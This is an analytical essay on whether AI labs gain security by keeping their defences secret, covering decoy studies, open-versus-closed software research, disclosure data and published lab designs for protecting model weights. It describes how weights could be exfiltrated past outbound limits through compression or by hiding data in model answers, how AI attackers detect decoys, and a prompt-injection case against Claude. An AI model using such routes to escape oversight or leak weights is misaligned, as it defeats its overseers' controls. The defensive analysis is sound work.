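|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| No | Yes | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
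| Yes | No | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Yes | Yes | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

Decoys slowed the attackers by a statistically significant amount on both measures. Every participant who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful break-in on a real machine. Of the commands these participants typed that contained a network address, 52 percent included a decoy's address. Six of them showed evidence of copying valuable files, compared with 13 participants in the groups without decoys, but this difference just missed statistical significance.

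The warning didn't weaken the effect overall and may have strengthened it. Among participants who faced decoys, those who were warned aimed one common attack tool at twice as many decoys (an average of 3.4, versus 1.7) and set off more alerts in total.

Other measures are harder to interpret. Warned participants touched their first decoy after about 12 minutes, compared with 21 minutes for unwarned participants, so the warning did not make them hesitate. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warned participants were hunting for the deception. Only 11 warned participants tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 unwarned participants. The researchers attribute this to slower progress, but some of the warned participants may have been more careful. A warning without decoys had no statistically significant effect, so the experiment gives little support for bluffing about decoys.

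The study has other weaknesses. Participants had one day for work that often takes a week or more, and faced no live defenders and no punishment. The decoys also doubled the number of machines to examine, which would slow anyone down. The paper omits non-significant comparisons between groups for lack of space, so its results may look more consistent than the full set. Still, the main finding held up in a second experiment, the Moonraker Study, in which fewer participants completed their task when the defenders used deception.

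These experiments used human attackers, but AI agents now do some of the same work. According to *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), criminals and spies were using ARTEX, an open-source framework for AI-run attacks, within about two months of its release in July 2026.

Decoys distract AI agents too, but it is less clear how well they prevent successful attacks. In *Perry* (2025), an attacker built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent about 90 percent of its commands on decoys. It stole data in none of ten trials with static decoys and in two of ten without any, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *AgentTrap* (2026) tested a decoy that adapts to the attacker's behaviour against eight AI agents. The agents' success rate against the real target fell only from 95.8 to 79.2 percent.

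Ghifiardi's *Optional Traps* (2026) separated the effect of deception from that of ordinary repairs. A small AI model stole records in all 20 sessions when a web page leaked a real access key, and in none of 20 when the leak was removed. Replacing the real key with a fake one could not reduce thefts further, but it let the system identify and cut off the attacker in 19 of 20 sessions. In a separate run, a legitimate AI agent also picked up the fake key, although it already had a genuine one. A lab that runs AI agents on its own network could face the same false alarms.

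Knowing how decoys work helps AI attackers a great deal. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) gave some AI agents an explanation of the telltale signs of common decoys. These agents identified 97 percent of the decoys, compared with 19 percent for agents without it. Both groups encountered nearly the same signs, but the uninformed agents did not recognise what they meant. The researchers also found that an attacker could disable one popular decoy without its monitoring detecting this.

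A lab can probably say that it uses decoys without losing much protection, and the announcement might slow down an intruder. It should keep the decoys' number, type, location and alarm triggers secret, and update the decoys regularly. An earlier survey that Cordeiro and colleagues cite found 7,605 decoys on the internet by sending each a single packet of data. Their owners had not updated 27 percent of them in the previous 31 months.

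### The complacency objection

Critics of obscurity worry that it makes the people who rely on it less likely to find and fix flaws. The security writer Bruce Schneier recalled that software companies used to deny flaws and leave them unfixed, until researchers began publishing them routinely. The same could happen inside a lab. An engineer who believes that no outsider knows about an old server has less reason to fix it, and colleagues who never see the plans cannot point out its flaws.

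*The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a related problem. Honest and criminal hackers choose which systems to search for flaws, and a hacker's chance of finding one first depends on their skill relative to others searching the same system. Closed systems are harder to search, but criminals usually gain more from a flaw than honest hackers do, so they are more willing to search them. The paper proves that, with enough hackers, criminals are more likely to be the first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one.

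The result fits a software product better than a lab's internal network. The proof requires that at least some honest hackers can examine open systems at no cost, but the law forbids strangers to test a lab's network, however much the lab publishes about it. Park and Park's definition of openness includes paying researchers for their findings and promising not to sue them. A lab can offer both to researchers it invites without telling everyone else how its network is secured.

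The model does not cover complacency. A lab can guard against it by not counting secrecy as protection when it decides whether a defence is good enough. It would then fix any fault its testers found as urgently as if thieves also knew about it. Outsiders cannot tell from a lab's silence whether it works this way or has stopped looking for faults.

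## What the record of open and closed software shows

Software companies have faced a similar choice for decades, and researchers have enough records to compare the results. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into a program that computers can run. Open-source projects publish the source code, while vendors of closed software distribute only the finished program.

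### Why openness can help both sides equally

Supporters of open source like to quote the programmer Eric Raymond, who wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Opponents reply that attackers have eyes too. In 2002, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson proved that the two effects cancel out under the standard assumptions of software testing. Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, set out the argument in roughly these steps:

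1. Each bug has its own chance of turning up in a test. Bug *i* stays hidden through *t* random tests with probability e^(−Eᵢt), where Eᵢ is smaller for bugs that are harder to find.
2. Testers find the obvious bugs first and fix them. In a large program, the chance that the next test hits a remaining bug falls to about K/t, where K depends on the quality of the original code. Ten times as much testing makes the program about ten times as reliable.
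3. Suppose that withholding the source code makes every bug λ times harder to find. If the testers had the source code and attackers do not, an attacker's chance of success per attempt is K/(λt), so secrecy helps.
4. If the testers also worked without the source code, their *t* tests achieved only as much as t/λ tests with it. They left λ times as much risk in the program, and the attacker's chance is (1/λ) × K/(t/λ), which equals K/t. The λ has cancelled out.

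Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature systems. With λ = 4, K = 1 and 10,000 hours of testing, an attacker needs about 10,000 hours to find a bug if everyone has the source code. If nobody has it, the testing is equivalent to only 2,500 hours of open testing, but the attacker works four times as slowly and so again needs about 10,000 hours. If only the attacker lacks it, the attacker needs about 40,000 hours.

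A commercial vendor may have this last advantage only at first, while its own staff test with the source code. Tens of thousands of outsiders may then try out a large product without the code, and Anderson argued that their combined effort soon outweighs the staff's. The vendor ends up close to the case in which λ cancels.

### Where the symmetry breaks

Anderson's result that open and closed software are equally secure holds under ideal conditions, and he did not claim that it holds in practice. It assumes that a program has many independent bugs, that people find them at random, and that somebody fixes each one immediately. It also assumes that the programs being compared start out equally good and are tested equally well. Anderson compared his result to the economic theorem that, under ideal conditions, every well-behaved type of auction raises the same amount of money. Real auctions differ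 enormously, and the theorem helps economists work out why.

| Assumption | How it can fail | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody fixes each bug immediately | Vendors worried about their image keep quiet and delay repairs | Favours openness |
| Testers are as good as attackers | Evaluators paid by the vendor often find less than hostile outsiders do | Favours openness |
| The original code is equally good | Programmers may take more care when strangers will read their work | Favours openness |
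| People search at random | Source code shows attackers which parts are new, where most bugs are | Favours secrecy |
| Bugs are independent | One published attack can lead researchers to many similar ones | Hurts systems that few people have studied |

Banks provided an example of the last problem. For about 20 years they used special processors to protect the PINs of cash machine customers. The processors had a clean record, mostly because few people outside the payment industry had paid them any attention or tried to break them. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000. Others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

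Anderson also showed why a defender can work much harder than an attacker and still lose. If a system has a million bugs, and each would take a billion hours to find on its own, an attacker who needs only one can find it in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, and so has roughly a 0.1 percent chance of having fixed the one the attacker uses.

### Does fixing flaws use them up?

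If a program contains a limited number of flaws, finding and fixing them should make further discoveries rarer. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla looked for this effect in a public database of flaws as it stood in May 2003. He followed two closed operating systems, Windows NT 4.0 (111 flaws) and Solaris 2.5.1 (106), and two open ones, FreeBSD 4.0 (39) and Red Hat Linux 7.0 (51). None of the four showed a convincing fall in the rate of discovery. He then grouped flaws by the year they entered the software and found a clear decline for only one of four years. Even on the most favourable reading of his data, it took about two and a half years to find half the flaws.

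Ozment and Schechter doubted that the database was accurate enough to settle the question, because it did not reliably record when each flaw had entered the code. Their paper *Milk or Wine* studied OpenBSD, an open-source operating system whose developers had long made security a priority, and used its public change history to date each flaw. Over seven and a half years people reported 140 flaws, of which 87 had been in the code from the start of the study. Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second.

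Security had improved, but slowly. Half of the older flaws that came to light had survived for at least 2.6 years, and a statistical model suggested that about a third of all older flaws were still undiscovered. Ozment and Schechter could not measure how many people were looking for flaws, so waning interest may explain part of the decline. But a longer study supports their conclusion. Shi, Zou and colleagues examined 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of the Firefox browser in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?* and found that both became more secure.

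These projects show that security can improve with age, but not that openness caused the improvement. Testing that requires comparing open software with closed software. *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (Schryen, 2011) did this for eight open and nine closed packages, including browsers, office software, databases and operating systems.

| Measure (median across packages) | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
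| Severity of published flaws, from 0 to 10 | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| Share of flaws that were highly severe | 30.3% | 46.0% |
| Share of published flaws still unpatched | 17.6% | 30.4% |

Open software did better on all three measures, but the differences in severity were not statistically significant. Schryen compared only 17 packages and could easily have missed a real difference. The study also counted only published flaws, so a vendor that fixed its flaws without publishing them would look better than it should.

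Patching varied more among closed packages than among open ones. Microsoft had left 4 percent of the known flaws unpatched in Office 2003 and 66 percent in Internet Explorer 7, both closed products. Schryen concluded that a vendor's policy matters more than whether it publishes its code, although open development seemed to prevent the worst patching records.

### Heartbleed and xz

Two cases test Raymond's claim about eyeballs. OpenSSL is an open-source library that encrypts much of the web's traffic. In April 2014 its developers fixed Heartbleed, a flaw that let anyone on the internet read fragments of a server's memory, sometimes including its cryptographic keys. The faulty code had been public for more than two years. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) notes that Neel Mehta of Google and researchers at the Finnish firm Codenomicon then found the flaw within days of each other.

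Anyone could read OpenSSL's code, but few people were checking it before the Heartbleed bug was found, even though a large part of the internet depended on it. The publicity brought the project more help. By the end of 2016, its developers were making three times as many changes a month and had fixed 91 vulnerabilities. A count of known flaws taken before Heartbleed would have made OpenSSL look safer than it was.

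The xz case involved sabotage of xz Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux. A contributor using the name Jia Tan did useful work on the tool for more than two years and became one of its maintainers. In early 2024 Jia Tan added a backdoor that would have let its owner run commands on many Linux servers. Jia Tan hid the malicious code in test files, which reviewers rarely examine, and put the step that activated it in the packaged release but not in the public code repository.

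No reviewer noticed the backdoor. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it in March 2024 because remote logins were taking about half a second longer than he expected. By then it had reached test versions of several Linux systems but few computers in everyday use. Openness had helped a stranger gain control of the project, but it also helped Freund trace the slow logins to their cause and warn everybody before the backdoor spread. A stranger would have found it harder to join a closed vendor, but an outsider who noticed a delay in that vendor's software would also have found it harder to find the cause.

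### Who should hear about a flaw, and when

People who find flaws in other people's software have three main customs for reporting them. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything immediately. This became popular in the 1990s among researchers tired of waiting for vendors to act. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor privately and waits for a patch before publishing. Under a fixed deadline, the finder also tells the vendor privately but publishes after a set period, typically 90 days, whether or not a patch is ready.

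Deadlines exist because vendors often have little reason to hurry. Customers suffer most of the harm from a break-in, while the vendor pays for the fix and bears the embarrassment. Anderson cited research showing that IBM used to fix bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. He once gave a vendor a grace period before publishing, and its departments spent the whole time arguing about which was to blame.

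The best-known data on whether disclosure speeds up repairs come from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010). The records came from CERT/CC, which coordinates disclosure, and the website SecurityFocus. Once a flaw became public, the vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Open-source vendors also patched faster than closed ones.

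Faster patches protect only the users who install them, and publication also informs attackers. Rescorla set out the trade-off for somebody who has just found a flaw. Disclosing it leads to a wave of attacks on users who haven't yet patched, at a cost of C_pub. If the finder stays silent, there is a probability *p* that somebody else will discover the flaw. In the worst case a criminal does so and exploits it secretly, at a cost of C_priv, before it becomes public anyway. Disclosure therefore reduces the harm only if

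p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

Much depends on *p*, the chance of rediscovery, which researchers have estimated from different kinds of data. Herr and colleagues counted cases in which two parties separately reported the same flaw in browsers, Android or OpenSSL. A RAND study, as reported by CyberScoop, examined a private stockpile of undisclosed flaws.

| Data | Share that somebody else also found |
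|---|---|
| Microsoft security bulletins, 2002–2004 (an earlier study by Ozment) | Just under 8% |
| Secret stockpile, 2002–2016 (RAND) | 0.9% after 90 days; 5.7% after a year; 40% after 14 years |
| More than 2,600 reported flaws (Herr and colleagues) | 12.7% overall; 10.8% in Chrome, 21.9% in Android |

If *p* is 12.7 percent, disclosure is worthwhile only when secret attacks would do about seven times as much damage as public ones. If *p* is 40 percent, they need to do only one and a half times as much. The true figure is uncertain. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND's sample was small and possibly unusual, and that the study measured how often flaws became public. Critics of secrecy worry more about foreign spies who rediscover a flaw and tell nobody.

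Rescorla found little evidence that disclosure was worthwhile. But he left out the possibility that fear of embarrassment makes vendors improve their software, because he knew of no good data on it. Arora and colleagues later supplied some data, at least on how quickly vendors make repairs.

### AI and closed code

All these studies describe a time when finding flaws took skills that few people had. In November 2026, Otto (2026), a journalist with no coding experience, described in *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* how he spent six hours with two free AI models and found a critical flaw in a WordPress add-on used by more than 40,000 websites.

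Experts with better tools find far more. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) is by the maintainer of radare2, an open-source program for taking other programs apart. He had spent years testing its million lines of code, and earlier in the year he had fixed every bug that an OpenAI system found. In October he applied to a free scanning service run by Anthropic. About two weeks later he received 372 reports of flaws, each with instructions for reproducing it, and found no false alarms among them. Anthropic's Mythos model also found old bugs in OpenBSD, which people had been checking for nearly three decades.

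The total is hard to determine. *AI Vulnerability Finding* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a social media estimate that 3 percent of all critical flaws ever recorded had been found in the previous month. Google found that flaws discovered by AI are more likely than others to let an attacker run code remotely (Kovacs, *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*, 2026).

So far defenders seem to have gained more than attackers. As of July, the security firm VulnCheck had seen attackers use only 1 percent of the flaws that AI had found (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). That figure doesn't include attacks that nobody noticed.

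Anderson's model suggests that the effects of a tool available to both attackers and defenders eventually cancel out, but the transition could be dangerous. Suppose AI lets everybody test 100 times faster, and a program has already had ten years of ordinary testing. Attackers would at first find flaws 100 times as fast as before. Even if defenders ran the same tools constantly and fixed everything immediately, attackers would still find flaws about nine times as fast as before after a year, and the rate would return to its old level only after about ten years. Real defenders are slower. Firefox's developers shipped 271 fixes for flaws found by Mythos in a single release, but pancake, who maintains radare2 alone as a hobby, notes that this took more than 100 developers roughly two months.

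Closed software faces a second change, because AI can now rebuild source code from finished programs. In October 2026, 404 Media reported that hobbyists were doing this with commercial video games, a job that used to take teams of volunteers years. This pushes λ towards 1. If λ fell suddenly from 4 to 1, a program that outsiders had tested only in its finished form would become four times as easy to attack, until its vendor caught up on the testing. The vendor has a head start because it owns the original code and can run the same tools on it first, but an old product with no maintainer has nobody to do this.

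Vendors of closed software will also find it harder to fix flaws quietly. Rescorla mentioned persistent rumours that attackers were studying patches to learn which flaws they fixed. As finished programs become easier to read, it becomes easier to compare the versions before and after a patch. Flaws may also stay secret for less time. Two people who run the same model on the same code are likely to find some of the same bugs, so the old estimates of rediscovery are probably too low now. However, the OpenAI system had missed the 372 flaws that Mythos found in radare2, so different models do not always find the same ones.

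### What carries over to a lab

A lab runs a great deal of ordinary software, such as Linux and web browsers. Like any other user, it benefits when researchers disclose flaws in that software, provided that it installs patches before thieves can exploit them. AI has made prompt patching more urgent. The usual case for disclosure also applies to software that a lab distributes to customers, since outsiders can reverse-engineer it.

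A lab has only one copy of the rest of its infrastructure, including the systems that connect its servers, control access to the weights and monitor for theft. It can fix flaws there without distributing a patch to users, so attackers have no patch to study. Rescorla allowed that finding flaws might be worthwhile after all if their owners could fix them without disclosing them, as a lab usually can.

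Outside testing differs even more. Anderson counted laws against reporting flaws as a form of closure, with much the same effect as a technical barrier. The law against breaking into a lab's network similarly keeps honest outsiders from testing it, but doesn't stop spies. The lab's own staff and hired testers, however, can work with full information.

In this case, λ does not cancel. With the figures used earlier, a thief would need 40,000 hours to find a flaw in a secret network and 10,000 in a published one. The comparison is rough, because a lab's network may have too few serious flaws for averages to be useful, and a former employee may already know the design. Even so, a lab has a better argument for secrecy than most software vendors do.

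The advantage lasts only if the lab keeps testing. If secrecy makes a thief's work four times as hard, but the lab, with nobody watching, does a quarter of the testing it otherwise would, the two effects cancel and the thief still needs only 10,000 hours. Researchers pushed software vendors with deadlines, and many vendors were still slow. A lab would have to create that pressure itself, for example by letting its hired testers publish their findings after a set period for repairs.

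A lab could also publish how many flaws its testers found and how long it took to fix them, without describing any it has not yet fixed. Readers would need to know how much testing was done, because a low count can mean that hardly anyone was looking, as was the case with OpenSSL before Heartbleed.

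## Security designs that labs have published

Labs have publicly described parts of their security since at least July 2023, when Anthropic published a post on requiring two people to approve access to model weights. One of the most detailed accounts is Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, released with its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is a level on Anthropic's own scale and is different from RAND's SL3. It is for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but could not rule it out.

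### What Anthropic described and what it left out

Anthropic had added more than 100 security controls, and it described four of them in some detail:

- An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically.
- Staff computers run only programs on an approved list.
- Programmers must sign changes to sensitive code cryptographically, and some changes need extra reviews.
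- A limit on outbound data restricts how fast information can leave the systems that hold the weights.

Anthropic summarised the rest by category, partly because security professionals would find them familiar. For example, it confirmed that it uses honeypots and automated alerts but did not disclose where the honeypots are or what triggers the alerts.

Some other omissions are harder to justify on security grounds. Anthropic did not list the important improvements to the design that outside auditors had suggested. It also said it was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, but did not say how many there were. A count would have shown readers how much of the design was in force without revealing where the gaps were to a thief.

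Anthropic was more open about which attackers it meant to stop. Its standard covers criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies, "basic" insiders and untargeted attacks by states. It excludes "sophisticated" insiders and states that single out Anthropic. The insider labels depend on access rather than skill. A basic insider has no access to the systems that process the weights and cannot request it. An engineer who uses those systems every day therefore counts as sophisticated and falls outside the standard, although two-party approval would still hinder them.

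Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company still commits to at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

### How a limit on outbound data works

Most of Anthropic's controls are standard practice elsewhere, but the limit on outbound data relies on the large size of the weights. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that such a large file is hard to move out unnoticed. RAND recommended this kind of limit in 2024, and Greenblatt (2024) worked out a similar proposal in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*.

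Suppose the weights fill two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and all data leaving the site passes through one connection. At 10 megabits per second, a thief who uses the whole connection needs about 18.5 days to copy the weights. At 1 megabit per second, the copy takes about 185 days. If the lab has a 5 percent chance of noticing the theft on any given day, the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed is 0.95 raised to the number of days the copy takes.

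The thief can save time by compressing the file. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) shrank a small model to a sixteenth of its size with little loss of ability. Ordinary compression has to leave a model ready to run, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with some extra training. The table applies their compression ratio to the two-terabyte file.

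| Speed limit | Time to copy | Chance of going unnoticed | Time if compressed | Chance of going unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 99% | 17 minutes | Over 99.9% |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 39% | 28 hours | 94% |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | Under 0.01% | 11.6 days | 55% |

Compressing a model more than offsets a tenfold cut in transfer speed, so a lab should base its limit on the size of the smallest copy worth stealing. Brown and colleagues found signs that larger models can be compressed even further.

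This control still works after it is published, whereas an alarm would not. If an alarm goes off when a server sends more than 50 gigabytes in a day to an unfamiliar address, a thief who doesn't know the threshold may try to send the whole file in one night and get caught. But one who knows it can send 49 gigabytes a day without setting off the alarm and finish in 41 days, or in three with compression.

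A lab has to set the limit on outgoing data high enough for its answers to customers. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* roughly estimates that OpenAI sends out a terabyte of text a day, and assumes a model of the same size. A limit just high enough for that text would let a thief take the whole model in about a day. The accompanying paper, *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), used language models to compress chat text to about a tenth of its size. With that compression, the lab could set the limit ten times lower, and the theft would take about ten days.

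A thief who used the entire connection would also cut off every customer and be noticed. A more careful thief would hide the weights in the wording of ordinary answers. To prevent this, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking the answers on a separate, trusted server. A model uses random numbers to choose among likely words, so the second server can repeat the calculation with the same numbers and check whether the words match. Computers differ slightly in their arithmetic, and a thief could still hide some data in those differences. In tests on one model, the check limited a thief to less than 0.5 percent of the information they could otherwise have sent. The researchers estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

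A limit on outbound data can fail for reasons that a short public description would not reveal. If it applies to each server rather than to the whole site, 10,000 servers sending 1 megabit per second each can together send out the two-terabyte file in about 27 minutes. If the servers' own software enforces the limit, a thief who controls the servers can switch it off. A thief could also carry the weights out on a drive. The limit does almost nothing to protect research secrets, since a 20,000-word memo takes about a second to send at 1 megabit per second.

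Anthropic described its limits on outgoing data as preliminary and did not publish their level. It expected them to become low enough over time to make it very hard to steal weights before anyone noticed. Setting the limits had already improved detection by forcing Anthropic to work out what data was leaving its systems. Anthropic could publish the shortest time a thief would need to copy a usable model under the limits, which outsiders could judge without learning the model's size.

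### OpenAI's posts and what followed

OpenAI published two posts on the subject in 2024. *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, from May, called for six measures to supplement existing security. The six, listed in The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*, include trusted computing for AI chips, isolated networks and audits designed for AI.

OpenAI's June post, *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), described systems the company was already running. Its research computers used Microsoft's Azure cloud and blocked outgoing connections unless the destination was on an approved list. Employees needed approval from more than one person to access stored model weights, and that access expired after a set period. GPT-4 suggested a narrow permission suited to an employee's task, and people checked the suggestion. OpenAI wrote only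 that it was intentionally withholding the details about detection.

OpenAI's approved list restricts where data can go, while Anthropic's control restricts how much can leave. A thief who takes over an approved destination could still send the weights there quickly. OpenAI also did not confirm which protections it used for weights, introducing them with "These measures may include", and it acknowledged that research sometimes required exceptions. An outside consultancy had tested the research systems, but OpenAI did not give its name or findings.

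In August 2026, OpenAI described a much stricter set-up in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI now required stronger isolation for programs that run model-written code, and had designed its network controls so that a thief or a model could not reach the internet by compromising just one program. Staff had removed potentially vulnerable shared services and cut back permanent access rights. Many Astra workloads were still on hold until staff could move them to the new set-up.

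The 2024 description may still have been accurate, because models had since become far better at breaking into computers. But the earlier post already mentioned several layers of defence and minimal access rights, and readers could not have told from it how much work remained.

### Designs meant to stop states

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues goes further than anything the labs have described. The task force behind it wants labs to be capable of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme with the same goal.

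The draft starts with a network that has no connection to the outside world. Inside it, "weight enclaves" hold the weights and run only approved, signed code. Each enclave occupies a single site, and hardware limits how fast data can leave it. Staff must use encrypted drives to move anything too large for that limit. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one does not expose the data. The draft lets each lab set the speed limit and suggests ways to stay within it, such as removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave.

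Such a limit might make it impossible to train one model across several sites, since the sites would need to exchange large amounts of data. The draft lists this as an open question and includes a request for evidence and ideas. Another open question is whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. The draft also names weaknesses in commercial chips. For example, the memory protection on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor. Publishing these weaknesses helps the many companies that buy the chips, and a well-funded thief could buy one and study it anyway.

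Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, as did former security chiefs of Google DeepMind and Google Cloud. The still incomplete list of contributors included nobody from Meta or Microsoft. Thiergart and colleagues warn that contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft.

Anthropic has been testing isolated networks itself. In May, it wrote in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) that it doubted they were feasible within one to two years. It postponed the first phase of the project from May to September (*Previous goals*, 2026). By October it had begun using some of the necessary controls and planned to run models in isolated environments soon.

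Anthropic redacted parts of its public roadmap, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. All its full-time employees can read the complete version. A state that recruits one of them can probably read it too, so the redactions mainly hinder attackers without an insider.

### Have the reasons for publishing held up?

The usual technical argument for publishing security designs is that it allows peer review. For example, Brown and colleagues, working outside the labs, showed that compression could cut the time needed to steal a model from months to days. RAND had already warned about compressed copies, but the new experiments showed how much a thief could gain. The researchers needed to know the general idea of a limit on outbound data, but no details of any lab's network.

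The best-documented challenge to a lab's published security standard is Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. It noted that the ASL-3 standard was meant to protect against corporate spies, while Anthropic kept weights in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. An executive at one of those companies could order staff to extract the weights from its own machines. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, replied that ASL-3 protections applied in every cloud environment, but that he couldn't discuss particular partners.

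Another Anthropic employee answered that such a theft was out of scope, because people at the cloud companies could also be sophisticated insiders. Habryka objected that nobody he had asked outside Anthropic understood the term that way. The exchange exposed an important ambiguity about who might carry out the theft, though it did not establish that anyone could. The employee offered to push for clearer wording but also concluded that such detailed commitments were probably a mistake, which shows how criticism can make a lab's next document vaguer.

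Outsiders have found technical flaws in Anthropic's products, which they can test from their own accounts. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reported one in which a malicious web page got Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer by following a series of links. Anthropic replied that its staff had already found the flaw, and the company fixed it. Outsiders have no comparable way to test the network that holds the model weights.

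Labs also publish to help one another. Anthropic wrote in *Activating ASL3 Protections* that it hoped the report would be useful to other companies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI require two-party approval, but the practice is much older than either company, so this isn't evidence that one copied the other. RAND and Greenblatt publicly proposed the outbound limit in 2024, Anthropic had a preliminary version by 2025, and the draft SL5 standard included a stricter one in 2026. This sequence is better evidence that published ideas influence standards than that labs adopt one another's designs.

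Common standards are still at an early stage. In July, speakers at a workshop held by NIST (2026), the US standards agency, presented the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework for AI data centres. NIST released its own draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), the same month. Labs can contribute to this work without publishing a plan of their own network.

OpenAI openly used its June 2024 post to recruit, including the words "and we're hiring". Whether the post attracted anyone is unknown. There is also little evidence on how disclosure affects a lab's reputation. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought somewhat better of Anthropic after reading its August disclosures, even though some were alarming, provided the company had not left out the worst. A lab that publishes to improve its reputation has an obvious reason to leave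 out the worst.

Anthropic also justifies its roadmap by saying that public goals push its departments to work together. The isolated-network project missed its original date but met the revised one, so a public deadline probably helps but doesn't guarantee much.

### Whether a lab has built what it describes

Sceptics can fairly object that a lab may publish an excellent design and never build it, or build it for only some of its systems. For example, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary, calls the design of Anthropic's monitoring thoughtful but notes that after-the-fact monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive computers. A reader who saw only the design would have overestimated the protection.

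A specific public description still has some value as evidence, because employees and auditors can contradict it. A lab can make the description more useful by reporting how fully it has implemented the measures. Outsiders learn little from "We use two-party approval." They would learn more if the lab added that the rule covers all but three stored copies of the weights, and that testers last tried to get around it in October. The lab wouldn't have to identify the three copies.

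Outsiders would still have to trust those figures unless somebody checked them. Apple's Private Cloud Compute uses attestation to prove what software its servers are running. Attestation can confirm part of a design, but it can't confirm whether staff follow the rules.

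## Whom secrecy keeps uninformed: states or the public

A lab that withholds details of its security wants to keep them from attackers, above all from states. One argument for disclosure is that secrecy does this badly and mainly affects other people:

1. States capable of stealing a lab's weights can learn how it protects them through its staff, its suppliers and its network.
2. Members of the public have no such sources.
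3. So when a lab keeps its security secret, it mostly keeps the public uninformed.

The argument leaves out criminals and other weaker attackers, who, like the public, usually have no source inside a lab. Whether it holds also depends on the kind of information, because an engineer whom a state recruits may know some parts of a lab's security well and others not at all.

### What one engineer took from Google

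Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 to write software for its AI data centres, which gave him authorised access to confidential material about their chips and software. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he began copying this material on 21 May 2022. He pasted it from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Over the next year he uploaded more than 500 files. The list of what they covered in the department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* includes Google's custom AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, but not model weights.

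Google already had many of the controls that a lab might describe in public. It monitored and logged certain data transfers, and it let only staff who needed a trade secret for their work open it. It compared the location of each login with door badge records and restricted network access for employees travelling to China. Using the notes application helped Ding avoid immediate detection. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at the office so that he would appear to be at work.

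Google first noticed Ding's uploads in December 2023, when he uploaded more files to a second account. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Three weeks later, Google learned that he had presented himself as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up at an investor conference in Beijing. It then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, which had begun 19 months before. Ding had already resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing. The FBI searched his home the day before the flight.

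In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. In his order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. He thought the evidence suggested only that Ding had come to want to profit from the theft.

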